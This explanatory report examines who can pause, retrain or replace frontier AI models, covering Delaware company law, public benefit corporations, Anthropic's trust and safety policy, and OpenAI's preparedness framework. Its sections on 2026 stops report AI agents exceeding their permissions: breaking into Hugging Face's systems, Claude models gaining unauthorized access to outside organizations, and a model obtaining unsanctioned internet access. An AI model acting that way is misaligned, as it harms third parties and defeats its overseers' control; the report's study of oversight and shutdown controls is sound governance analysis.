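# Who may pause, retrain or replace an AI developer's models: ownership, boards and mission provisions

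## The three decisions and the legal terms needed to trace them

Frontier AI developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two of the best known. Like other companies, these developers have shareholders who put in money, a board of directors legally in charge of the business, and executives who run it. In most companies, the people with the most money at stake have the most say over who sits on the board. Several AI developers deliberately give a founder, a body of trustees or a nonprofit far more say in choosing directors than its financial stake would normally give it. A list of the largest investors is therefore little help in finding out who could halt a model, change how it behaves or take it off the market.

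Pausing, retraining and replacing a model are three different decisions. Pausing a model means stopping or delaying its training, release or operation. Retraining it means changing its behaviour or values through further training. Replacing it means withdrawing it from use and putting another model in its place.

### Pausing, retraining and replacing a model

Anthropic's delay in training its next model is a plain example of a pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, that training would be put off by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he wanted time to tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. He also wanted to improve the model's alignment,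 meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November to January and held back the general release of new advanced models. Headlines called both steps a pause on a release. A developer can also pause training that is already under way. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic halted the training of unreleased models for several weeks earlier in 2026, after incidents that included unauthorized actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. A pause can also come at the last step before public release. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers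 raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Once a model is in service, pausing it means switching off access for people who already use it.

A developer might retrain a customer-service model that keeps promising refunds its operator does not owe. The developer collects conversations in which this happened, corrects the answers and trains the model further until the promises stop. It can do this late in the original training run, in the weeks before release if testers find the fault, or after release by putting a revised model behind the existing product. Outsiders may not notice a change made after release, since the product's name can stay the same.

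The clearest case of replacement is when a developer retires an old model and sends its customers' requests to a newer one. A developer can also replace a model before release. If a model looks unsafe halfway through its training, the developer can take it out of internal testing and continue with a different one, and on the planned release date it can ship a smaller model instead of the one it had announced.

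All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on computers it controls and gives customers access over the internet. But some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, pointed out that nobody can undo such a release. Users can keep running a flawed version, and the developer cannot make them install a corrected one. The developer's board still controls the next model, but for the published one, the decision that mattered was whether to release it.

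### What directors decide and what stockholders vote on

Company law treats pausing, retraining or replacing a model as a business decision, much like closing a factory, and its general rules determine who makes that decision. For Anthropic and many other American companies, those rules are Delaware's. Under section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who manage it, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, takes precedence over the company's other internal rules. It can assign one of the board's powers to someone else, so nobody can be sure who controls a company's models without reading it.

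Boards of large companies mostly leave management to a chief executive and other officers, whom they appoint. These officers settle most questions without a board vote, but the board can take back any decision. It can also delegate nearly all its powers to a committee, even one with a single director. When the full board votes, a majority of the directors present decides, as long as a majority of all directors is present. The charter, or the bylaws that rank below it, may require more directors to attend or agree.

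Stockholders, the American legal term for shareholders, vote each year to elect directors. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win. Stockholders also vote on a few large changes, mainly charter amendments, under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*; mergers, under its *Subchapter IX. Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*; and the sale of all or substantially all the company's assets, or its dissolution, under its *Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*.

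All four ordinarily require the board's approval and a majority of all outstanding votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Stockholders can veto these actions, but they cannot bring about a merger that the board opposes by voting for it. Even after they approve a sale of assets, the board may abandon it without asking them again. However, stockholders can dissolve the company without the directors if every stockholder with a vote consents in writing, and a lender whose loan is secured by the company's assets can enforce its rights and sell those assets without a stockholder vote.

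Nothing on the list concerns what a model does or when it goes on sale. But weights are assets, so a developer that sold the weights of its main models outright might be selling substantially all of its assets, and owners normally vote on such a sale. The statute does not define "substantially all". According to a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker, Delaware judges ask whether the assets are "quantitatively vital" to the company's operation, and whether the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. Neither a six-week delay nor retiring an old model is a sale, so the test does not apply to them.

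An unhappy stockholder might sue over a pause that loses money. Amodei called his company's delays "costly", according to Scripps News. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for the company and its stockholders rather than for themselves. The duty of loyalty requires good faith and no self-dealing, and the duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's own summary of its company law, the business judgment rule stops a court from second-guessing a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, so long as most of them had no conflicting interest in it, even if the decision turns out to have been unwise. The rule protects a board that loses money by pausing a model, and equally a board that releases one after honest and careful thought and turns out to be wrong.

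### How a charter separates votes from money

AI developers depart from these defaults mostly through their shares. A share class is a group of shares to which the charter gives its own votes, economic rights and conversion rules. Economic rights are a share's claim on dividends and on the proceeds of a sale. Votes and economic rights need not go together. Under section 151, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends*, a class may have full votes, limited votes or none, and under section 141(d) the charter may let a class elect its own directors.

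A golden share is a single share, or a handful, that carries a special power, such as a veto or the right to choose some directors, but little or no claim on money. Anthropic's Class T stock is similar. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe a few shares with very small economic rights whose holders elect directors. They write as the company's outside counsel on the arrangement, so their account is reliable on the design but naturally favorable to it.

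The holder of a share like that needs some reason not to use it for private gain. One option is a purpose trust, whose trustees pursue a stated purpose rather than look after property for particular beneficiaries, as they would in an ordinary trust. Trustees of a purpose trust hold Anthropic's Class T shares. Another option is a nonprofit parent, an organisation with a charitable purpose and no owners to enrich, which controls a company by choosing its directors. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI this way.

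A company can also have a public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit corporation, or PBC, as a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC. The form alone does little to keep a mission in place, though, because a company can amend its purposes through the ordinary process of board approval and a bare majority of the votes.

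Mission lock-in refers to provisions that make a company's purpose, or the power of those who guard it, hard to remove. Delaware law provides one such protection automatically. If an amendment would change the powers of a share class for the worse, the holders of that class vote on it separately and can block it. Drafters can also add a supermajority requirement, which sets the required vote above half, such as at two-thirds. Under section 242(b)(4), only the same supermajority can later delete that requirement, so a bare majority cannot remove it first and then pass the change it was blocking.

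### An invented company

Suppose a developer called Fulmar has 100 ordinary shares with equal economic rights. Its founder and chief executive owns ten of them, and investors own the other ninety. Each of the investors' shares carries one vote, and each of the founder's carries about 9.37, so she casts 93.7 of the 183.7 votes, or 51%. A trust holds one special share, which pays no dividend and carries no general vote, but the charter lets the trust elect three of Fulmar's five directors. The ordinary shareholders elect the other two.

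| Holder | Share of the money | Share of the general vote | Directors elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10% | 51% | 2 |
| Investors | 90% | 49% | 0 |
| Trust | 0% | 0% | 3 |

The founder fills both ordinary seats because each goes to the candidate with the most votes. A charter may instead provide for cumulative voting, which lets a holder cast all her votes for one candidate. The investors' 49% would then be enough to fill one of the two seats.

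Selling Fulmar through a merger requires approval from the board and a majority of the votes. The trust's three directors control the board and the founder controls the vote, so either side can block a sale but neither can approve one alone. The investors can neither block a sale nor approve one alone. Even if they all voted for a generous offer, they would have only 49% of the votes, and the founder could still block it. Her 10% economic stake is enough because, under section 212(a) of the Delaware Code, a majority of the stock means a majority of the votes wherever a charter gives shares unequal votes. She could also sell her own ten shares without the board's approval, if the charter allows it, but the buyer would get at most her votes and the two of five board seats that come with them.

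Dismissing the chief executive is simpler. *The Delaware Way* lists hiring and firing executive officers among the board's decisions, and three votes out of five are enough unless the bylaws set another procedure. The trust's three directors are a quorum by themselves, so the founder's two cannot stop a vote by staying away. But if one of the three misses a meeting that the other four attend, the vote can tie at two against two, and the chief executive keeps her job. The trust cannot dismiss her itself. It picks directors, who then owe their duties to Fulmar and its stockholders and may come to disagree with the trust.

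Most of the founder's ways to fight back fail. Under section 141(k) of the Delaware Code, only the holder of the special share can remove its three directors without cause, though the founder's 51% might still count toward removing a director for serious misconduct. She also can't amend the charter to take away the share's powers without the board's approval and a separate vote by the trust.

The trust could lose control of the board through the bylaws, which set the number of directors unless the charter does, and which stockholders can adopt by vote. If Fulmar's charter gave the trust "three directors" but left the size of the board open, the founder could enlarge the board from five to nine, win the four new seats at the next election and have six votes against three. A charter clause fixing the board at five prevents this. A majority of directors still might not hold a majority of votes,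 because a charter can give some directors more votes than others.

On an ordinary day, the founder can stop a release as chief executive, as can whichever manager she has put in charge of launches. The trust's three directors can overrule her, either by ordering a stop or by ordering a release she has stopped to go ahead. Her 51% of the general vote and the investors' 90% of the money don't help them here, because stockholders have no vote on releases. The founder has only her job and two allies on the board, and the three directors can remove her from the job. The same is true of retraining or replacing the model, unless Fulmar's charter gives one of those decisions to someone else.

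A real developer's documents are longer, but the questions can follow the same order. The first is who makes day-to-day decisions, because that person will in practice stop the run or approve the launch. The second is who can remove that person, which leads from the chief executive to the board and then to whoever elects the board. The third is what binds all these people, from fiduciary duties to the mission clause, the charter text that states the company's public purpose. The fourth is who can change the rules, and here the clauses on board seats and bylaws deserve as close a reading as the mission clause. The last is who can apply pressure without a board seat: investors who can withhold money, partners the company depends on, employees who can leave, and governments.

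## Who takes the decision inside the company

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and who decides how to respond to the results. These frameworks are the best public guide to who makes the day-to-day decisions. They are company policies rather than charter provisions, so a developer can change them without asking its stockholders. Most deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and leave other decisions, such as changing a chatbot's tone or retiring an unprofitable model, to ordinary managers.

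A decision to hold back a model usually starts with research staff, who run the tests and watch the logs. They report to a safety lead, who weighs the risk and advises the chief executive. A board committee and then the full board sit above the chief executive. At each step, it helps to ask whether a person can stop the work or only recommend stopping it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) does not count the ability to warn, audit or publish as control, and it treats a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

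The chief executive and the board also depend on what staff notice. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized network traffic from the company's AI agents, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Until then, the chief executive and the board could have stopped the work but had no reason to do so.

### Anthropic's two decision-makers

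Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for training or release that depend on it. The company's own specialists first assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which covers all its released models and some that only its staff use. Other employees criticize the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. The report then goes to the chief executive and the officer. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

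On the plainest reading, both must approve, so either can say no. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them, and the officer is an employee whom a chief executive can ordinarily replace. The policy also refers to the board as a whole and gives its committee on safety and risk no separate role.

Telling the board is enough unless "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, in which case the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Suppose the company finds that a new model could help a skilled team make a biological weapon, but rivals already sell equally able models with weaker protections. If that comparison is a large part of the case for release, the directors and trustees have to vote.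 If Anthropic argues instead that its own safeguards are good enough, the two officers can decide without them. The policy leaves judgment calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of those two officers and so makes the first judgment on whether their decision needs a board vote.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each new model. It must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, but this timetable is not designed for emergencies. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 after its launch in June 2026 lasted about 18 days, short enough to begin and end between two reports. For a stop that short, the officer's general duty to approve development and release decisions and the chief executive's ordinary authority over the business are more relevant.

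Since April 2026, the policy has let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the trust must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. Employees who think the company is breaking the policy can report this anonymously, and the board gets an update on such reports every quarter. At least one director must be able to receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. These provisions don't let the trust or an employee halt a model, but they make it harder for the two officers to keep a disagreement to themselves.

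### OpenAI's advisers and chief executive

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets up a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders. Before a launch that the framework covers, the group reviews a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and, if the model has reached a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the protections inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive or his delegate then accepts or rejects the advice. The same leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The group cannot "filibuster", because leadership can decide without it.

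The group does have the power to make the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. A model it places outside the framework can launch without either report.

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions and demand information. The full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent provision, but the legal difference is small because a Delaware board can overrule its officers in any case. The timing of when directors find out matters more in practice, and neither company has to wait for its directors before an ordinary release.

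| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Internal specialists draft a Risk Report | Staff test the model and write the two reports |
| Advising | Employees and, usually, trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
| Deciding | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or his delegate |
| Board's part | Hears afterwards; votes if the case leans heavily on comparison with rivals | Committee can review; board can reverse |
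| Changing the framework | Board approves, after consulting the trust | Advisory group recommends; leadership decides |

The last row shows a substantive difference between the companies. Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's approval to change the policy, while OpenAI's chief executive can change the framework through the same process he uses for a launch, though the board can reverse him.

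OpenAI's rules date from April 2025 and may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, and put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. There is also a dispute about who now does the work the advisers rely on. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

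The decision-maker at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is harder to identify. Under the February and September 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels can go on general release only after a corporate body has found the written case for its safety adequate. The February version gave a few examples of such bodies, including an internal AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council. Someone other than the research team must therefore approve the release, but the framework doesn't identify the person who would answer for the decision.

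### The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's policy used to contain a firmer rule. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The second version, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

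The company's reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to build protections while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that stopped would also lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from a stricter list that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

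Two duties to delay remain, and both are narrow. The first applies when Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

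The narrowness comes largely from the definition of "highly capable". A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI systems doing AI research have dramatically sped up progress, which the company takes to mean as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two. Since July, the company has specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely make up for a slowdown from other causes. A model that doesn't meet this definition triggers neither duty, even if it could greatly help someone make a weapon.

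The argument against the change is that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, which is exactly when the company will want to get out of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue for a limit on AI systems that build other AI systems, and compare it to the way stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make that decision in a panic. The comparison applies just as well to Anthropic's old pledge. The pledge's replacement leaves executives to make most of the decision under pressure, while they watch what competitors are doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues do accept much of the company's premise, writing that a developer that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world any safer.

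The old pledge was also weaker than a trading halt, because Anthropic judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate and could rewrite the policy, as it then did. The new version removed a duty to pause, but Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks appropriate. Whether the change matters therefore depends on how the company behaves when none of its remaining duties applies, and some evidence on that emerged later in 2026.

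OpenAI had already allowed itself a similar exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for common safety standards, so that companies would not fall behind for taking more precautions. Altman and Brockman left open how the standards would be enforced.

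### OpenAI's stops in 2026

OpenAI repeatedly paused work on its models in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pauses followed a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company then paused certain frontier work that could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was also pausing activities involving its unreleased model Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's highest danger level, "Critical", for cyberattacks.

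On 18 August the company disclosed a broader stop. It had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

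At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The August pause on Astra was narrower, since it applied only to work that fell short of the new security requirements. The pause may well be consistent with the rule, because the required halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. But that also means the company writes the standard that ends its own halt. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed with their work for "as long as it takes" to bring the training runs up to the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. She gave no date for restarting. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate would make the final judgment on whether a run meets the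 requirements.

OpenAI's next halt was broader but shorter. On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's own account. InfoCom reported that OpenAI later said it had lost ground to competitors by halting, and had decided to do so without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If that is accurate, it is fairly good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop on its own, at least for a few days.

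OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI posted on 18 November 2026, cites this model as one the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI writes only that "we" shelved the model and paused training runs, without naming who decided. The framework suggests that Altman or someone acting for him did. The post is not detailed enough to show whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended either step or Altman acted first.

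According to the same post, OpenAI's determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviewed every covered launch. The new wording may be softer because the post also covers research and models that only employees use, which involve many more decisions. Even so, it leaves OpenAI more room to proceed without the group's advice.

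The company has at least made stopping faster. According to IT之家, its Control Room system can cut off further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each need to build their own off switch. Rosenbacke and colleagues would call this technical control. They distinguish it from institutional control, which depends on whether an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to use the technical control. If that person has to wait for a meeting before giving the order, the 35-second cutoff is of little use.

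### Anthropic's stops in 2026

That summer, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its model evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practices tasks) for several weeks. Neither of the policy's two remaining duties to delay requires this kind of stop, so the company used the freedom it had spelled out in April.

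The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is a cleaner test because Anthropic said it had decided on the delay independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the registration document for the company's stock market listing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down on its own. The delay is weak evidence against that conclusion, because six weeks is a small part of the time it takes to develop a model, and a company can more easily put off training that has not begun than abandon a run on which it has already spent heavily.

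Amodei made the announcement himself, and he is one of the two people the policy puts in charge of such plans, so his announcement is not evidence that the board asked for the delay or voted on it.

### Retraining and retiring models

These procedures don't cover most retraining. OpenAI's framework covers an update only if the new version could plausibly reach a danger threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risk. If a model was below the "High" threshold, a version fine-tuned from it ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. OpenAI could therefore make a model blunter, more flattering or more willing to argue about politics without submitting the change to its Safety Advisory Group.

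Developers describe the behavior they want in separate documents. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it reorganized on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the new text and said it was exploring new training methods to help. Whoever approves the document decides how the models should behave, but the models change only when someone decides to train them on it.

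Anthropic's equivalent is a published constitution for Claude. In the January 2026 version, the company asks the model not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct, retrain, pause or shut it down. Claude may object, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on the process behind it. The company's official decision-making processes have the final say on safety, which Anthropic bases on its responsibility for Claude's training under current laws and norms, not on any special wisdom. If thieves took the weights, or an employee tried to train the model without authorization, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but it still should not deceive anyone or resist being shut down.

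This account only works if people inside the company know what its official processes are, and those processes involve the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board. Rosenbacke and colleagues raise the same point about a draft code of conduct that Microsoft AI published in September 2026, which also forbids its models to resist correction. They think the rule is right for a machine but doesn't settle who can switch it off and who is accountable for failing to do so.

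An insider with enough access could also retrain a model secretly. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including training that conflicts with the constitution. It recommends that, once AI can do most AI research, controls be strong enough to stop even a chief executive from tampering with a model. This recommendation is for the whole industry, so Anthropic has not promised to achieve it alone.

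Replacing an old model is usually a product decision, and users have had more influence over it than any safety committee. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's manner, and within days Altman restored it for paying customers. Users had no vote in the decision, but they could cancel their subscriptions and embarrass the company. Their pressure delayed the removal until February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT.

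In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expresses about its successors, though it did not commit to acting on them. With the weights preserved, Anthropic could put an old model back into service if its replacement turned out badly, but the company would still decide whether to do so.

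### What embedded evaluators can and cannot do

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same. An ordinary outside tester may get a finished model for a limited time, but an evaluator working inside the company could follow a model during training and might learn of a problem before the executives have decided how to describe it.

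How much evaluators see depends on which employees' level of access they have. Since July, Anthropic has had to share its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, while the rest of its regular staff get a version with minimal redactions. The company explained that some information is important to the assessment but too sensitive to share widely as the company grows. An evaluator with the same access as regular staff could therefore miss important evidence.

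At most laboratories, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop a model. An embedded evaluator who thinks a model is unsafe therefore has to persuade someone who can stop it. At Anthropic, that means the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer or, if they refuse, the board. The evaluator could put more pressure on them by publishing the objection, if the evaluator's contract allows it.

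Anthropic's policy already provides for another kind of outsider, the external reviewer of a Risk Report, in more detail. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. They receive the report with almost nothing removed and may publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details. But the company must commission a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision, so a critical review is more likely to affect the next model than the one reviewed.

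A developer could go further and sign a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this as a later step. For now they ask only that each laboratory publish who holds which power and record who made each important decision. A laboratory can do both without slowing its work or waiting for its rivals to agree.

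## What a mission clause requires and who can enforce it

Directors who pause a model, or refuse to, may have to defend the decision in court. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Whether the mission clause in a PBC's charter can force a pause depends on what duties directors have regarding the stated purpose and who can sue them if they neglect it.

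### What directors have to balance

Delaware's rules for PBCs are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, in the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Ordinary company law applies except where these sections change it. Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as stockholders. Founders can choose almost any kind of benefit, including artistic, medical or scientific ones.

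Anthropic's stated mission is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026), a software developer who looked at the company's Delaware charters, found that the 2021 version instead gave the aim as humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", so Anthropic has already changed its mission clause once. Neither version mentions pausing. A board could cite the current version to justify holding a model back until it is safer, or releasing it quickly because doctors could use it.

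Section 365 requires directors to balance this benefit against the interests of stockholders and of people the company affects, but it sets no weights or order of priority. Suppose a PBC has a finished model that should earn $5 billion in its first year, but its testers think the model would make online fraud easier. The directors might meet this duty whether they release the model, release it only to selected customers, or hold it for six months.

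Under the same section, directors who make such a choice meet their duties to the company and its stockholders if they inform themselves, have no conflicting interest, and don't choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors who refused to look at the testers' results would lose this protection, as would a director with a secret stake in a customer waiting for the release. Owning stock in the PBC is not normally a conflict, so a founder with billions of dollars in stock can vote on a pause that would lower its price.

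Directors are also unlikely to pay damages. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365(c), a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance the required interests properly has committed neither, unless the charter provides otherwise. Founders who want a stricter duty therefore have to write it into the charter.

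At least every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then assesses the company against them. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though the charter or bylaws can require both. A developer could choose the number of safety papers it publishes as its main measure, and report good progress even if it released a dangerous model during that period.

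### What it takes to sue

Under section 367, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares with a market value of at least $2 million on the day they sue are also enough, even if they amount to less than 2%.

If all shares are worth the same, the 2% and $2 million thresholds are equal at a company worth $100 million, and the $2 million threshold applies to any larger listed company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion. Two percent of that is $30 billion, which very few investors could put together. Now that Anthropic is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, or about one 750,000th of the company. OpenAI was still unlisted in May 2026, when the Daily Journal, a California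 legal newspaper, reported that Musk had described it as an $800 billion venture. At that value, plaintiffs would have needed $16 billion of stock.

The listing therefore made Anthropic's duty much easier to enforce. A small pension fund could sue, or a few dozen stockholders worried about AI could pool their shares. They would still have to meet the other conditions for suing on a company's behalf. Section 327, for example, requires plaintiffs to have owned stock at the time of the decision they are challenging, so an activist could not buy shares after a bad release and then sue over it.

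Even the lower threshold seems to prevent Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from suing. The trust votes through a single Class T share, which has no economic rights and which the trustees can't sell, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. One share is far below 2%, and a share that nobody can buy has no obvious market value. Instead of suing, the trust would have to remove the directors it elects. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's operating company and easily meets the threshold, but it has little need to sue directors it can replace.

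People harmed by a model can't sue under the statute, because directors owe no duty to anyone merely for having an interest in the public benefit or being affected by the company's conduct. If attackers used a PBC's model to shut down a hospital, neither the hospital nor its patients could sue the directors for balancing badly. They might have a claim against the company under other laws, such as negligence or product liability law. OpenAI faces several wrongful-death suits, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), but those concern the harm itself.

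That leaves stockholders, who have the least reason to complain when a company puts money first. Some may even sue because the board gave up too much profit, since the board must also weigh their financial interests. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, identifies a similar weakness in the oversight of Anthropic's trust. The company and some of its larger, longer-standing stockholders can sue the trustees. According to the chapter, they might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who allow something unsafe and profitable.

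### Why directors may pause a model but seldom must

Anthropic's directors could probably defend the six-week delay to training under section 365, especially because the company had warned investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic cautions that pursuing the public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a stronger warning from the filing, that the company may make decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". An investor who bought stock after that warning would struggle to claim that Anthropic had promised to avoid such decisions.

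A board that refused to pause would be just as well protected. Its directors could argue that rivals already sell similar models, that customers benefit or, as Anthropic does, that a developer has to stay at the frontier to do useful safety research. A judge could disagree with all of this and still find for them, because the test is whether any sensible person could have approved the decision. A suit might succeed against directors who had refused to read a warning of mass casualties, but most disputes over a release are less extreme. *Amoral Drift* found very little public litigation against directors over a company's purpose, so courts have few precedents.

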